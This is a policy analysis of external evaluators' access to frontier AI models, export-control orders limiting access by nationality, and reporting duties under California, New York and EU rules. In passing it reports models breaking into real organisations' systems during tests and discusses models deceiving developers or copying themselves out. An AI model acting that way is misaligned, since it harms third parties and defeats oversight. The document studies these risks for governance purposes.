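Outside evaluators often need deeper access than most of the developer's own employees, but closer supervision by the developer makes their findings count as less independent. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators currently get too little access. Evaluators who can only prompt the model, and have only a few days to do it, can miss dangerous abilities, or overestimate them because they can't repeat a test. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

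The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a phrase in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Matching phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses low risk | "best practice" |
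| AL2, grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant rise in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3, white-box | Full internals, including activations and gradients | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

The match with the Code is the proposal's own interpretation, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change. A bigger problem for a register is that the levels measure how far an evaluator can see into the model, not how much harm the evaluator could do with it. Black-box access can include prompts to a helpful-only version of the model with its filters turned off. Recording this access as "AL1" would give the lowest level to a tester who could ask an unfiltered model for help with a weapon.

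The labels can also mislead about permissions. Charnock and colleagues define white-box access to include fine-tuning, but Hurel and colleagues, who adopted the three levels, list it under AL2. A developer should therefore record the actual permission, such as "may fine-tune", and add the level only as a summary.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could leak secrets, misuse a model or carry what they learn at one developer to another. They think the safeguards other industries use with auditors can probably manage these risks. Evaluators could have temporary accounts that close automatically and give access only to what their task requires. Audit trails would record which files they opened, and escorts could accompany them on site. A liaison at the developer could coordinate the work and would be an obvious person for the evaluator to tell when a member of its own staff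 leaves. These measures take staff time, and some AI companies may not have anyone with the right experience.

### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues examine the security side in more detail. They consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier AI companies, and held three workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project. The result is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to theft of the model, to bypassing its safeguards and to other risks. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government testers. These are some of its ratings:

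| Access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Stolen logins | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | No rating |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Servers and other infrastructure | Medium | Low | High | High |

"High" means that an attack would be much harder without this access, while "medium" means that the access helps but isn't the main route. Even prompting gets a medium rating for theft, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can distil it by training another model on them. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access, because a backdoor or a removed safeguard would affect everyone who used the model afterwards.

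The last column of the matrix matters most for contractors, but it gives no rating for an evaluator who can still read a model's internals after a contract ends. Such a person could go on copying weights. The omission also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that lingering access makes every other threat worse. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and open to revision, and the missing one should be added. Developers should treat a departed tester's access to the weights as the most urgent to revoke.

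The leak of Meta's language model LLaMA shows the limit of approving recipients by name. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A list of approved researchers could narrow down the possible sources of such a leak, but it couldn't identify the source if hundreds of people had received identical files, and it wouldn't help recover the copies.

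### Logging without compromising the test

Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log test sessions and review the logs to guard against theft. But companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice may store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs only with the evaluators' permission, which limits what they can log.

The rule protects the value of the test. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model to answer them well without making it any safer. It could also see which danger the evaluators suspected and prepare a reply before they finished. But an investigator would need those same questions and answers if a tester used a helpful-only model to plan a crime.

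An event log seems compatible with the rule because it doesn't record what anyone types. It could show that a tester logged in after a contract ended, but it couldn't distinguish a permitted virology question from a private request the same tester made an hour later.

The evaluator could narrow the gap by keeping the content and sending the developer the latest value of a hash chain every day. The value reveals nothing useful about the questions but would expose any later change to the records. The contract could require the evaluator to keep the records for a year and let an independent auditor read them after a serious incident. The developer couldn't look for misuse itself in the meantime.

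A developer could also scan requests automatically without keeping the text. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. A developer would still need evaluators' permission to use such a system on their requests, since scanning is a form of analysis. The system would also flag much of their ordinary work.

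Giving up content records makes some incidents harder to detect. In July 2026, a review by Anthropic of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The environment had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A list of authorised testers would not have revealed the break-ins, because nobody had asked the models to attack real organisations.

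Anthropic could find these incidents because it had kept the transcripts, but the earliest still went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Casar's office. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If an independent evaluator had run the tests and refused to let Anthropic store them, the search would have depended on the evaluator's own records. A contract that protects an evaluator's tests should therefore require the evaluator to search its records promptly when a developer reports a new kind of failure.

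## Restricting access by nationality

The register entries described so far include each person's employer but not their citizenship. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell quickly enough which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### The order and the letters that ended it

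Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to invited partners on Tuesday 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a "foreign person" anywhere, or to any destination worldwide, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

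The order arose mainly from a dispute over the model's safeguards rather than concern about Anthropic's staff. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also describes American concern that some partners receiving the model were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The order restricted access by nationality mainly because the government used export law, which controls who may receive something and where.

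Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This is plausible for a product with hundreds of millions of users. An employer knows much more about its staff than about its customers, but Anthropic has not explained whether it could have distinguished between its own employees by status, or whether its American employees kept any internal access after 12 June.

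On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

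The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with stronger filters. This was odd, and odder still for an engineer who worked directly with the weights, which the two models share. The exemption also mentioned only employees, so on a literal reading a foreign contractor at Anthropic still needed a licence unless the contractor's own employer was on the list.

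Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that his letter expressly covered access by foreign persons inside the United States. Anthropic had agreed to several conditions, including looking for security risks and addressing them, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. Access returned on 1 July.

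### Who is a foreign person

The order relied on a rule about *deemed exports* in the Export Administration Regulations. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is legally treated as having exported it to that person's country.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of a few other protected groups. The regulations take these groups, which include refugees and people granted asylum, from section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code, an anti-discrimination law. People with pending asylum claims, engineers on ordinary work visas and foreign companies are all foreign persons.

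Anthropic's statement used the term "foreign national", which in everyday use is broader than "foreign person". A French citizen with an American green card is a foreign national but not a foreign person. A company that used passports to decide whom to suspend would therefore have suspended people the order did not cover.

Most export controls also depend on the country. Under the rule quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to their "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". For example, an engineer might have been born in China, become a Canadian citizen in 2020 and now work in San Francisco on a visa. A release to her would count as an export to Canada, or to the United Kingdom if she had since become a permanent resident there. Her place of birth doesn't matter, and the rule stops applying to her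 once she has a green card.

The June order made these distinctions irrelevant because it covered every foreign person, whether Canadian or Chinese. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented, since the order rested partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The order's other legal basis was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

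### Whether prompting a model is an export

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who can read a model's weights has received the technology, or something very close to it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control. Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release.

The rule is much harder to apply to prompting, because a person who prompts a model sees its answer but not its weights or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. According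 to Mayer Brown, BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The government could reply that a user can distil a model by collecting enough of its answers, so access amounts to a slow release. Harvard Law Review answers that if the chance of laborious extraction doesn't make object code a release, it's hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that a model's answer might contain "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack are one example. But that would justify controlling particular answers,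 and the order covered whole models.

The argument against treating prompts as exports looks stronger, at least under the rules as they stood in June, but no court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Whichever reading is right, a company that receives such an order on a Friday evening, under threat of criminal penalties, can't wait for a judge, so it has to be able to comply with the broad reading first and argue for the narrow one later.

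Many testers have access somewhere in between. A tester who reads a model's activations or gradients learns something about how it is built, which is closer to a release than reading its answers. If a court ever adopted the narrow reading, a company whose register had precise access tiers could apply it by selecting only the people who can reach the weights or internals, instead of everyone with an account.

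The government has since written new rules on remote access, but they concern computing power. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on the use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to certain companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the test is whether the customer company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another listed country. The citizenship of the individual user does not matter. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS did not have to decide whether remote use is itself an export.

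The same rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally removed the weights of some advanced models from the export control list; the Biden administration had added them in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced the control (Holland & Knight, 2026, *Controls In The Cloud*). By early December no general American rule appears to have required a licence for a foreign employee to use a frontier model.

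Another letter could still change that immediately for a single company. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the June order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. He added that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for reviewing models. Outsiders may not learn of the next letter, because BIS sends them confidentially. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether any other AI developer had received such a letter, but no answer appears to be public.

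### What a register needs to carry out an order

To suspend access only for foreign persons within hours, a company must already know the citizenship or immigration status of everyone with access, because it couldn't collect documents from more than a thousand people in that time. The register therefore needs to record each person's status, the date it was verified and a date for checking it again, since people gain and occasionally lose permanent residence.

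The register must allow "unknown" as a value for a person's status. The cautious response to an order is to suspend people of unknown status along with known foreign persons, so anyone whose status is missing would lose access. The gaps are likely to be largest among vendors' staff, whose employers may hold the only lists of names.

In the invented company, 1,200 employees and 150 contractors can prompt Model K. Of the employees, 420 are foreign persons. Vendors have confirmed the status of only 60 contractors, and 15 of those 60 are foreign persons. The table applies an order and an exemption like those from June and assumes that none of the contractors' employers is on the exempt list.

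| People who can prompt Model K | Number | After the order | After the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, not foreign persons | 780 | Keep access | Keep access |
| Employees, foreign persons | 420 | Suspended | Restored |
| Contractors, not foreign persons | 45 | Keep access | Keep access |
| Contractors, foreign persons | 15 | Suspended | Still suspended |
| Contractors, status unknown | 90 | Suspended | Suspended until the vendor replies |

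With these records, the company can leave 825 people at work after the order and 1,245 after the exemption. Without them, it would have to suspend all 1,350. The exemption depends on who employs each person, so if the register recorded nationality but not employer, the company could carry out the order but not apply the exemption.

A person's location may matter as well as their nationality. Lutnick's letter covered exports "to any destination worldwide" as well as releases to foreign persons. If prompting a model counts as an export, even an American employee might need a licence to log in from the London office. The access log is a better source for location than the register, because it records devices and could record the country of each connection.

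Many people use a model without logging in to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to look for internal tools, automated workflows and AI agents that might call a restricted model on behalf of a foreign employee or contractor. For example, a coding assistant might send difficult questions to the restricted model by default, or switch to it when another model is busy, without its users knowing. The law firm therefore tells companies to check aliases and fallback settings as well as the model's name.

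A company ordered to cut off one person's access also has to cut off everything that acts on that person's behalf. Suppose Ana Ferreira, the biologist who was testing Model K, is a Portuguese citizen on a work visa, and an order arrives while her two agents are grading answers. The company has to close her account, cancel the credential that would otherwise work for up to an hour, and stop both agents. One change in the register can do all of this if each agent's permissions depend on hers, but an agent that runs under a tool's general account would keep running.

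Her entry might then contain these fields, in addition to the ones it already had:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Export status | Foreign person; verified 11 January; check again when her visa is renewed |
| Country for export purposes | Portugal |
| Licence or exemption | None |
| Programs acting for her | Agents 88 and 88-1 |
| Suspension | 12 March, 18:05, under a Commerce Department letter of the same day |
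| Substitute | An older model that the order does not cover |

The June order would not have needed the second field, but an ordinary export control would. The last two fields follow Greenberg Traurig's advice to keep records of when access stopped and what replaced it. They also help Ferreira if a manager later asks why she did no testing in March, because the register shows that the government's order stopped her.

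### The models the order did not name

Lutnick's letter covered two models by name. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that broadly supports the Trump administration, argues in *Under the Radar* (2026) that this left a large gap, because foreign employees who lost access to Mythos 5 could have kept using a better model that the public had never heard of. Its example, "Mythos 5.5", is hypothetical, but the paper also cites unnamed reports that a real successor finished training in late June and faced no export controls. It estimates that in early 2026 the models inside top AI companies were about two months ahead of public ones.

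The institute has a good point about the letter's wording. An order meant to keep a capability from foreigners achieves little if they can use something more capable in the same office. The name "Mythos 5" also leaves unclear which models the order covered. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5 is presumably still Mythos 5, but a new model trained from one of its checkpoints may not be. The company can't apply any interpretation of the order consistently unless the register shows which model each internal variant came from.

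The institute's figures on staff are less convincing. It claims that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that perhaps as many as 50 per cent of the researchers are "unvetted Chinese nationals". If both figures were right, very few researchers would come from India, Canada, Europe or anywhere else abroad. "Foreign nationals" may also include permanent residents, to whom an export order would not apply.

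If even a third of a company's researchers are foreign persons, an order that covered successor models would stop much of the work on those models. Rozenshtein similarly argues that a control on weights could lock out some of the people needed to repair the flaw that worried the government. The institute proposes that developers tell the government about unreleased models, rather than proposing such an order. Officials would then know what foreign and American employees were using, but this reporting wouldn't by itself take access from anyone.

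### What discrimination law allows

A company might bar foreign employees from using its most capable unreleased model without being ordered to. It would then face two main rules in American employment law.

Section 1324b forbids most employers with at least four employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. This ban protects American citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not visa holders. When employers check whether someone is allowed to work in the United States, they may not ask for extra documents because of that person's citizenship or national origin.

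Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by national origin, which means roughly where a person or their ancestors came from. It covers working conditions as well as hiring, so it is the more relevant rule for someone who keeps her job but loses access to a model she needs for it. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a rule based on citizenship is not automatically discrimination by national origin, but can be if it has that purpose or effect. A company might have a defence if it barred every foreign person from a model, but its defence would be much weaker if it barred only employees of Chinese descent, including American citizens.

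Section 1324b has an exception for distinctions by citizenship that a law, regulation or executive order requires. An employer that obeyed the June order could probably rely on this exception. Export law, however, never requires a company to refuse access to a refugee, because it takes its protected groups from section 1324b and so doesn't treat refugees as foreign persons. A company that refuses a refugee access therefore can't use export law to justify it. In 2023 the Justice Department published guidance telling employers that export controls don't justify reserving jobs for American citizens.

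On 13 June Anthropic had a legal duty to keep foreign persons away from Mythos 5. That duty had ended by 1 July, so if a foreign employee was still locked out then, it was by the company's own choice. A register should record the legal basis for each suspension, and the company should lift the suspension when that basis ends.

The Justice Department's settlement with General Motors in April 2023 shows how an ordinary export check can go wrong. The carmaker handled controlled technology, so it had to know which of its workers were foreign persons. According to the department, it combined this export check with its check of permission to work, and required permanent residents to show a valid foreign passport before they could start. Neither check required a passport, since a green card proves permanent residence, and a permanent resident may not have a current passport. General Motors agreed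 to pay a civil penalty of $365,000 and to separate the two checks.

An AI company can avoid this mistake by asking everyone the same question about export status, and only after they have accepted a job. The form could ask whether the person is an American citizen or national, a permanent resident, a refugee or someone with asylum. A "yes" is enough, because export law treats all of these groups alike. Only people who answer "no" have to give a country. Each person should be free to choose which document to show as proof.

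A small export control team, separate from recruiters, can keep the documents and put only the result in the register. Managers who approve access need to see that result only when an order or licence is in force. The system can apply the status automatically when an order arrives. This arrangement makes it harder for a manager to quietly prefer Americans for a project because a foreign colleague might one day lose access.

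Nationality is a rough measure of risk. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden a recording device in an executive conference room. The charges are unproven. He is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so an order like the one in June would not have restricted his access. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues for vetting staff according to risk, so that American companies can keep recruiting researchers from abroad. For an unreleased model, a company could apply the same background checks to everyone who can read the weights or prompt a helpful-only version, regardless of nationality. Such checks would take more work than a filter on citizenship, but they would also cover American staff.

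## What must be reported to governments

A government that wants to know how a company controls an unreleased model can make the company report accidents, regularly describe how it uses the model internally, or hand over records when officials ask. A rule may impose one of these duties without the others. California, New York and the European Union all require some reporting, but none requires a developer to routinely name the people who use its models.

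| Regime | Incident reports | Regular reports | Records on request | Names of model users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Large developers summarise their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No specific power | Not required |
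| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | To an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | The same summaries, on a schedule that the office accepts | No specific power, but the office can add reporting rules | Not required |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | A Model Report before release, with later updates | The Commission can demand documents and information | Not routinely; a request might cover them |
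| US review framework, voluntary and unpublished | Unknown | Unknown | Detailed access logs, reportedly | Probably in the logs |

### Stolen weights and the injury condition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer's incident report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report has no field for the people involved, although a company could name them in the description.

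Whether a company has to report depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident". The definition covers accessing, changing or copying a model's weights without authorisation, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The theft of a company's best model would therefore not require a report under this heading if nobody was hurt. The definition also covers loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Only the last heading can require a report before any harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

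A person who steals a frontier model's weights by copying them to a disk does not cause catastrophic harm as the law defines it, however much the weights are worth. The threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. Intangible property counts, and the weights might well be worth that much. But the harm must also come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model that copied itself out of the company might qualify, if a court accepted that copying is a loss even though the developer still has the original. California could then receive a report when a model escapes but not when an engineer sells the same files.

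The 24-hour rule has a similar gap, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a company learns that somebody has stolen its weights and plans to use them in an attack tomorrow. Nobody has been hurt yet, so on a literal reading the theft isn't a critical safety incident, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to report it within 24 hours, though the company would presumably call the police anyway.

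The same bill uses a broader definition of an incident in its section on employees who report dangers. There, unauthorised access to weights counts if it causes injury or damage to or loss of property. An employee's job might therefore include managing a kind of incident that the employer has no duty to report. The bill gives no reason for the difference between the definitions.

New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same injury condition. The version the legislature first passed did not, and was therefore stricter on stolen weights. Under that version, unauthorised access to weights was reportable if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The governor signed the law in December 2025 and an amendment, negotiated with lawmakers, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes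 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York has a stricter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation, and it should record when it first had those facts. With a good register and log, it may need only an hour to establish who used an account, which could otherwise take most of the three days.

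The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It may not cover an unreleased model that runs in Texas and has users only in California, though a single engineer logging in from Manhattan might bring that model under the law. A company would need to know where the model's users are to tell whether the law applies.

### Regular reports on internal use

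California and New York require regular summaries only from large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. These developers must summarise any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York the state's own office must agree to the change.

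Neither law lists what a summary must contain. A company could describe the risk from insiders as low without revealing whether 20 people or 2,000 can use the model. The confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues propose would include that number, but neither state requires such an annex.

The public won't see the summaries either, because both states exempt them from their public records laws. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later and may include anything else the state's office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

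Large developers' duty to publish and follow a framework may affect access registers more than the incident rules do. The framework must cover, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. If a company promises in its framework to withdraw access to weights on the day somebody leaves, it can break the law by leaving an account open, even if nobody uses it. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague, since California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and New York's can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

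New York requires large developers to file a statement listing their main owners and three people whom officials can contact, and to renew it at least every two years. The state legislature let the office decide what else the statement must include and also let it consider further reporting rules. The office could plausibly use these powers to ask how many people have each kind of access, without waiting for a new law.

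Neither law gives officials a specific power to demand a register or log, though an attorney general who sued a company could seek both as evidence. Both states let a developer meet the incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard that state officials have approved. New York would still require copies of the reports.

### Europe's deadlines and demands for information

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies to far fewer companies than the AI Act as a whole. Its chairs drafted it assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

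Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day category expressly includes the theft of weights, whether a person takes them or the model copies itself out. Signatories must therefore report a serious theft even if nobody has been hurt, unlike developers in California and New York.

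The word "serious" still leaves room for judgement. The theft of a frontier model seems to qualify, while one login by a former employee probably doesn't. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences for people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and doesn't mention weights. A developer that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that it has no duty to report a theft that had none of these consequences.

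After the first report, signatories send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the reports' contents, including the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the corrective actions and the root cause. The list does not include staff names. A company would find it hard to explain a theft by an insider without mentioning that person, but it could use a job title or code number instead of a name.

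The Code's recitals also give a good reason to keep an access log before anything goes wrong. Signatories recognise that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before they learn of it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories keep incident reports for at least five years and other records of their safety work for at least ten.

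The Model Report is Europe's nearest equivalent to the American summaries. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to creating one before placing a model on the market (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition). The report describes how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and which security measures protect it, but doesn't list the people who have access. For the most capable models on sale, signatories normally update it at least every six months. A model that stays inside the company may never need a Model Report, although the Code's commitments on security and incidents cover a model's whole life.

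Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand documents from developers, along with any other information necessary to assess whether they comply. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model. Breaking the rules can cost a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

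The Commission sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq, which reports that one set asked how developers protect their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks". "Human" risks presumably include insiders, but the text of the requests isn't public. The Commission did not identify the recipients at first. In October, the headline of the cash.ch article reported that Brussels wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI models.

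The Commission might be able to demand a register with names, because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them adequately, and a list of who can reach the weights is relevant evidence. But the Commission can request only necessary information, and it can check most things without names. A register with a code number for each person would show how many people have access, for how long and with whose approval. If an entry looked wrong, officials could then ask about that person. There is a precedent for requesting names, since European financial regulators already receive insider lists that include them on request. It is not known whether any of the August requests covered a register.

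### The American review framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to create a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, a developer can work with the government to determine whether the scheme covers a model, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order requires protections against insider risk for the models under review. It states that the scheme is not a mandatory licensing system.

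Officials went through the finished framework with AI companies at the White House in early August but do not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The White House declined to comment. The main public evidence about access is a later Axios report based on unnamed sources. It says that during the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", the models would stay in high-security environments, and detailed logs of who used them would be required.

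The report doesn't specify whose employees these are, who would keep the logs or who could read them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes the sentence to mean the developer's own staff. If that natural reading is right, this is the only one of the four regimes that expressly calls for a log of individual users. But a developer that gives the government access to its best model would also want to limit how many officials can use it, and the order's protections against insider risk could serve that purpose. The limit might therefore apply to the developer's staff, to government officials or to both.

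Even on Nolan's reading, the framework would miss much of a model's internal use. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement on 7 April 2026. A 30-day review ending on that date would have started on 8 March, so the limits and logs would not have covered the first 12 days of use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, so the limits and logs from a 30-day review would have missed roughly the first five.

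A strict limit would also interrupt the company's own safety testing just before release, when testing is likely to find problems that need fixing. The framework may allow such work. Campus Technology cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to continue A/B testing (comparing two versions of a model) without government interference. The White House reportedly agreed.

It is unclear whether any company has applied the framework. Nolan reports that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to it, but Campus Technology found that no participant had publicly described a final agreement. These reports don't mention a completed review, though one may have taken place since. A source told Nolan that officials had not clearly explained two of the framework's main terms, "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", so a company may not know in advance whether its model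 is covered.

The secrecy could affect state reporting too. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the framework's nondisclosure rules are part of such a contract, a company might argue that it cannot tell California about an incident during the review. Nobody outside the process can check whether the framework has this effect. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators called for a public framework and asked the administration to reply within 30 days in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. Publishing at least the rules on access seems reasonable, since disclosing a requirement to log users would reveal nothing about the government's secret cyber tests.

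### A contractor who kept access for three weeks

Suppose that on 5 February 2027 a contractor stops working for the invented company that trains Model K. His employer forgets to tell the company, so his account stays open. He uses the unreleased model on 9 February to finish a spreadsheet and on 18 February out of curiosity. On 26 February the company compares its register with the employer's staff list, finds the mistake and closes the account. The company is a large developer, has signed the EU Code and has users in New York.

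If the account allowed only prompting, the company has no incident to report in California or New York. On an ordinary reading, a prompt gives no access to the weights, and nobody was hurt. Two harmless prompts would probably not count as a serious breach under the EU Code either. Even if he had asked the helpful-only version about making a weapon, the company would have nothing to report in either state, provided no harm followed.

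Now suppose his account could read the weights, and the log shows he copied them on 18 February. On 10 May, the police tell the company that someone used the copy to help make a poison that seriously injured two people.

| What the company learns | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February: two harmless prompts | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| 26 February: he copied the weights | No report | No report | Report by 3 March |
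| 10 May: the copy led to two serious injuries | Report by 25 May | Report by 13 May | Report of the injuries by 25 May |

The European AI Office would learn of the theft within five days, while California might not hear of it for 88 days. Until then, state officials could not warn other companies or look for the copy unless the company told them voluntarily. The dates in the last row apply only if the police can connect the poison to the stolen model. If they can't, the company may never have to report the theft in either state.

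The regular reports might not mention the episode either. California and New York require summaries of risk assessments but not lists of control failures. The company would have good reason to revise its assessment if it had assumed that contractors lose access when they leave. Breaking a promise made in its published framework would be a more serious legal problem, especially if the contractor could read the weights.

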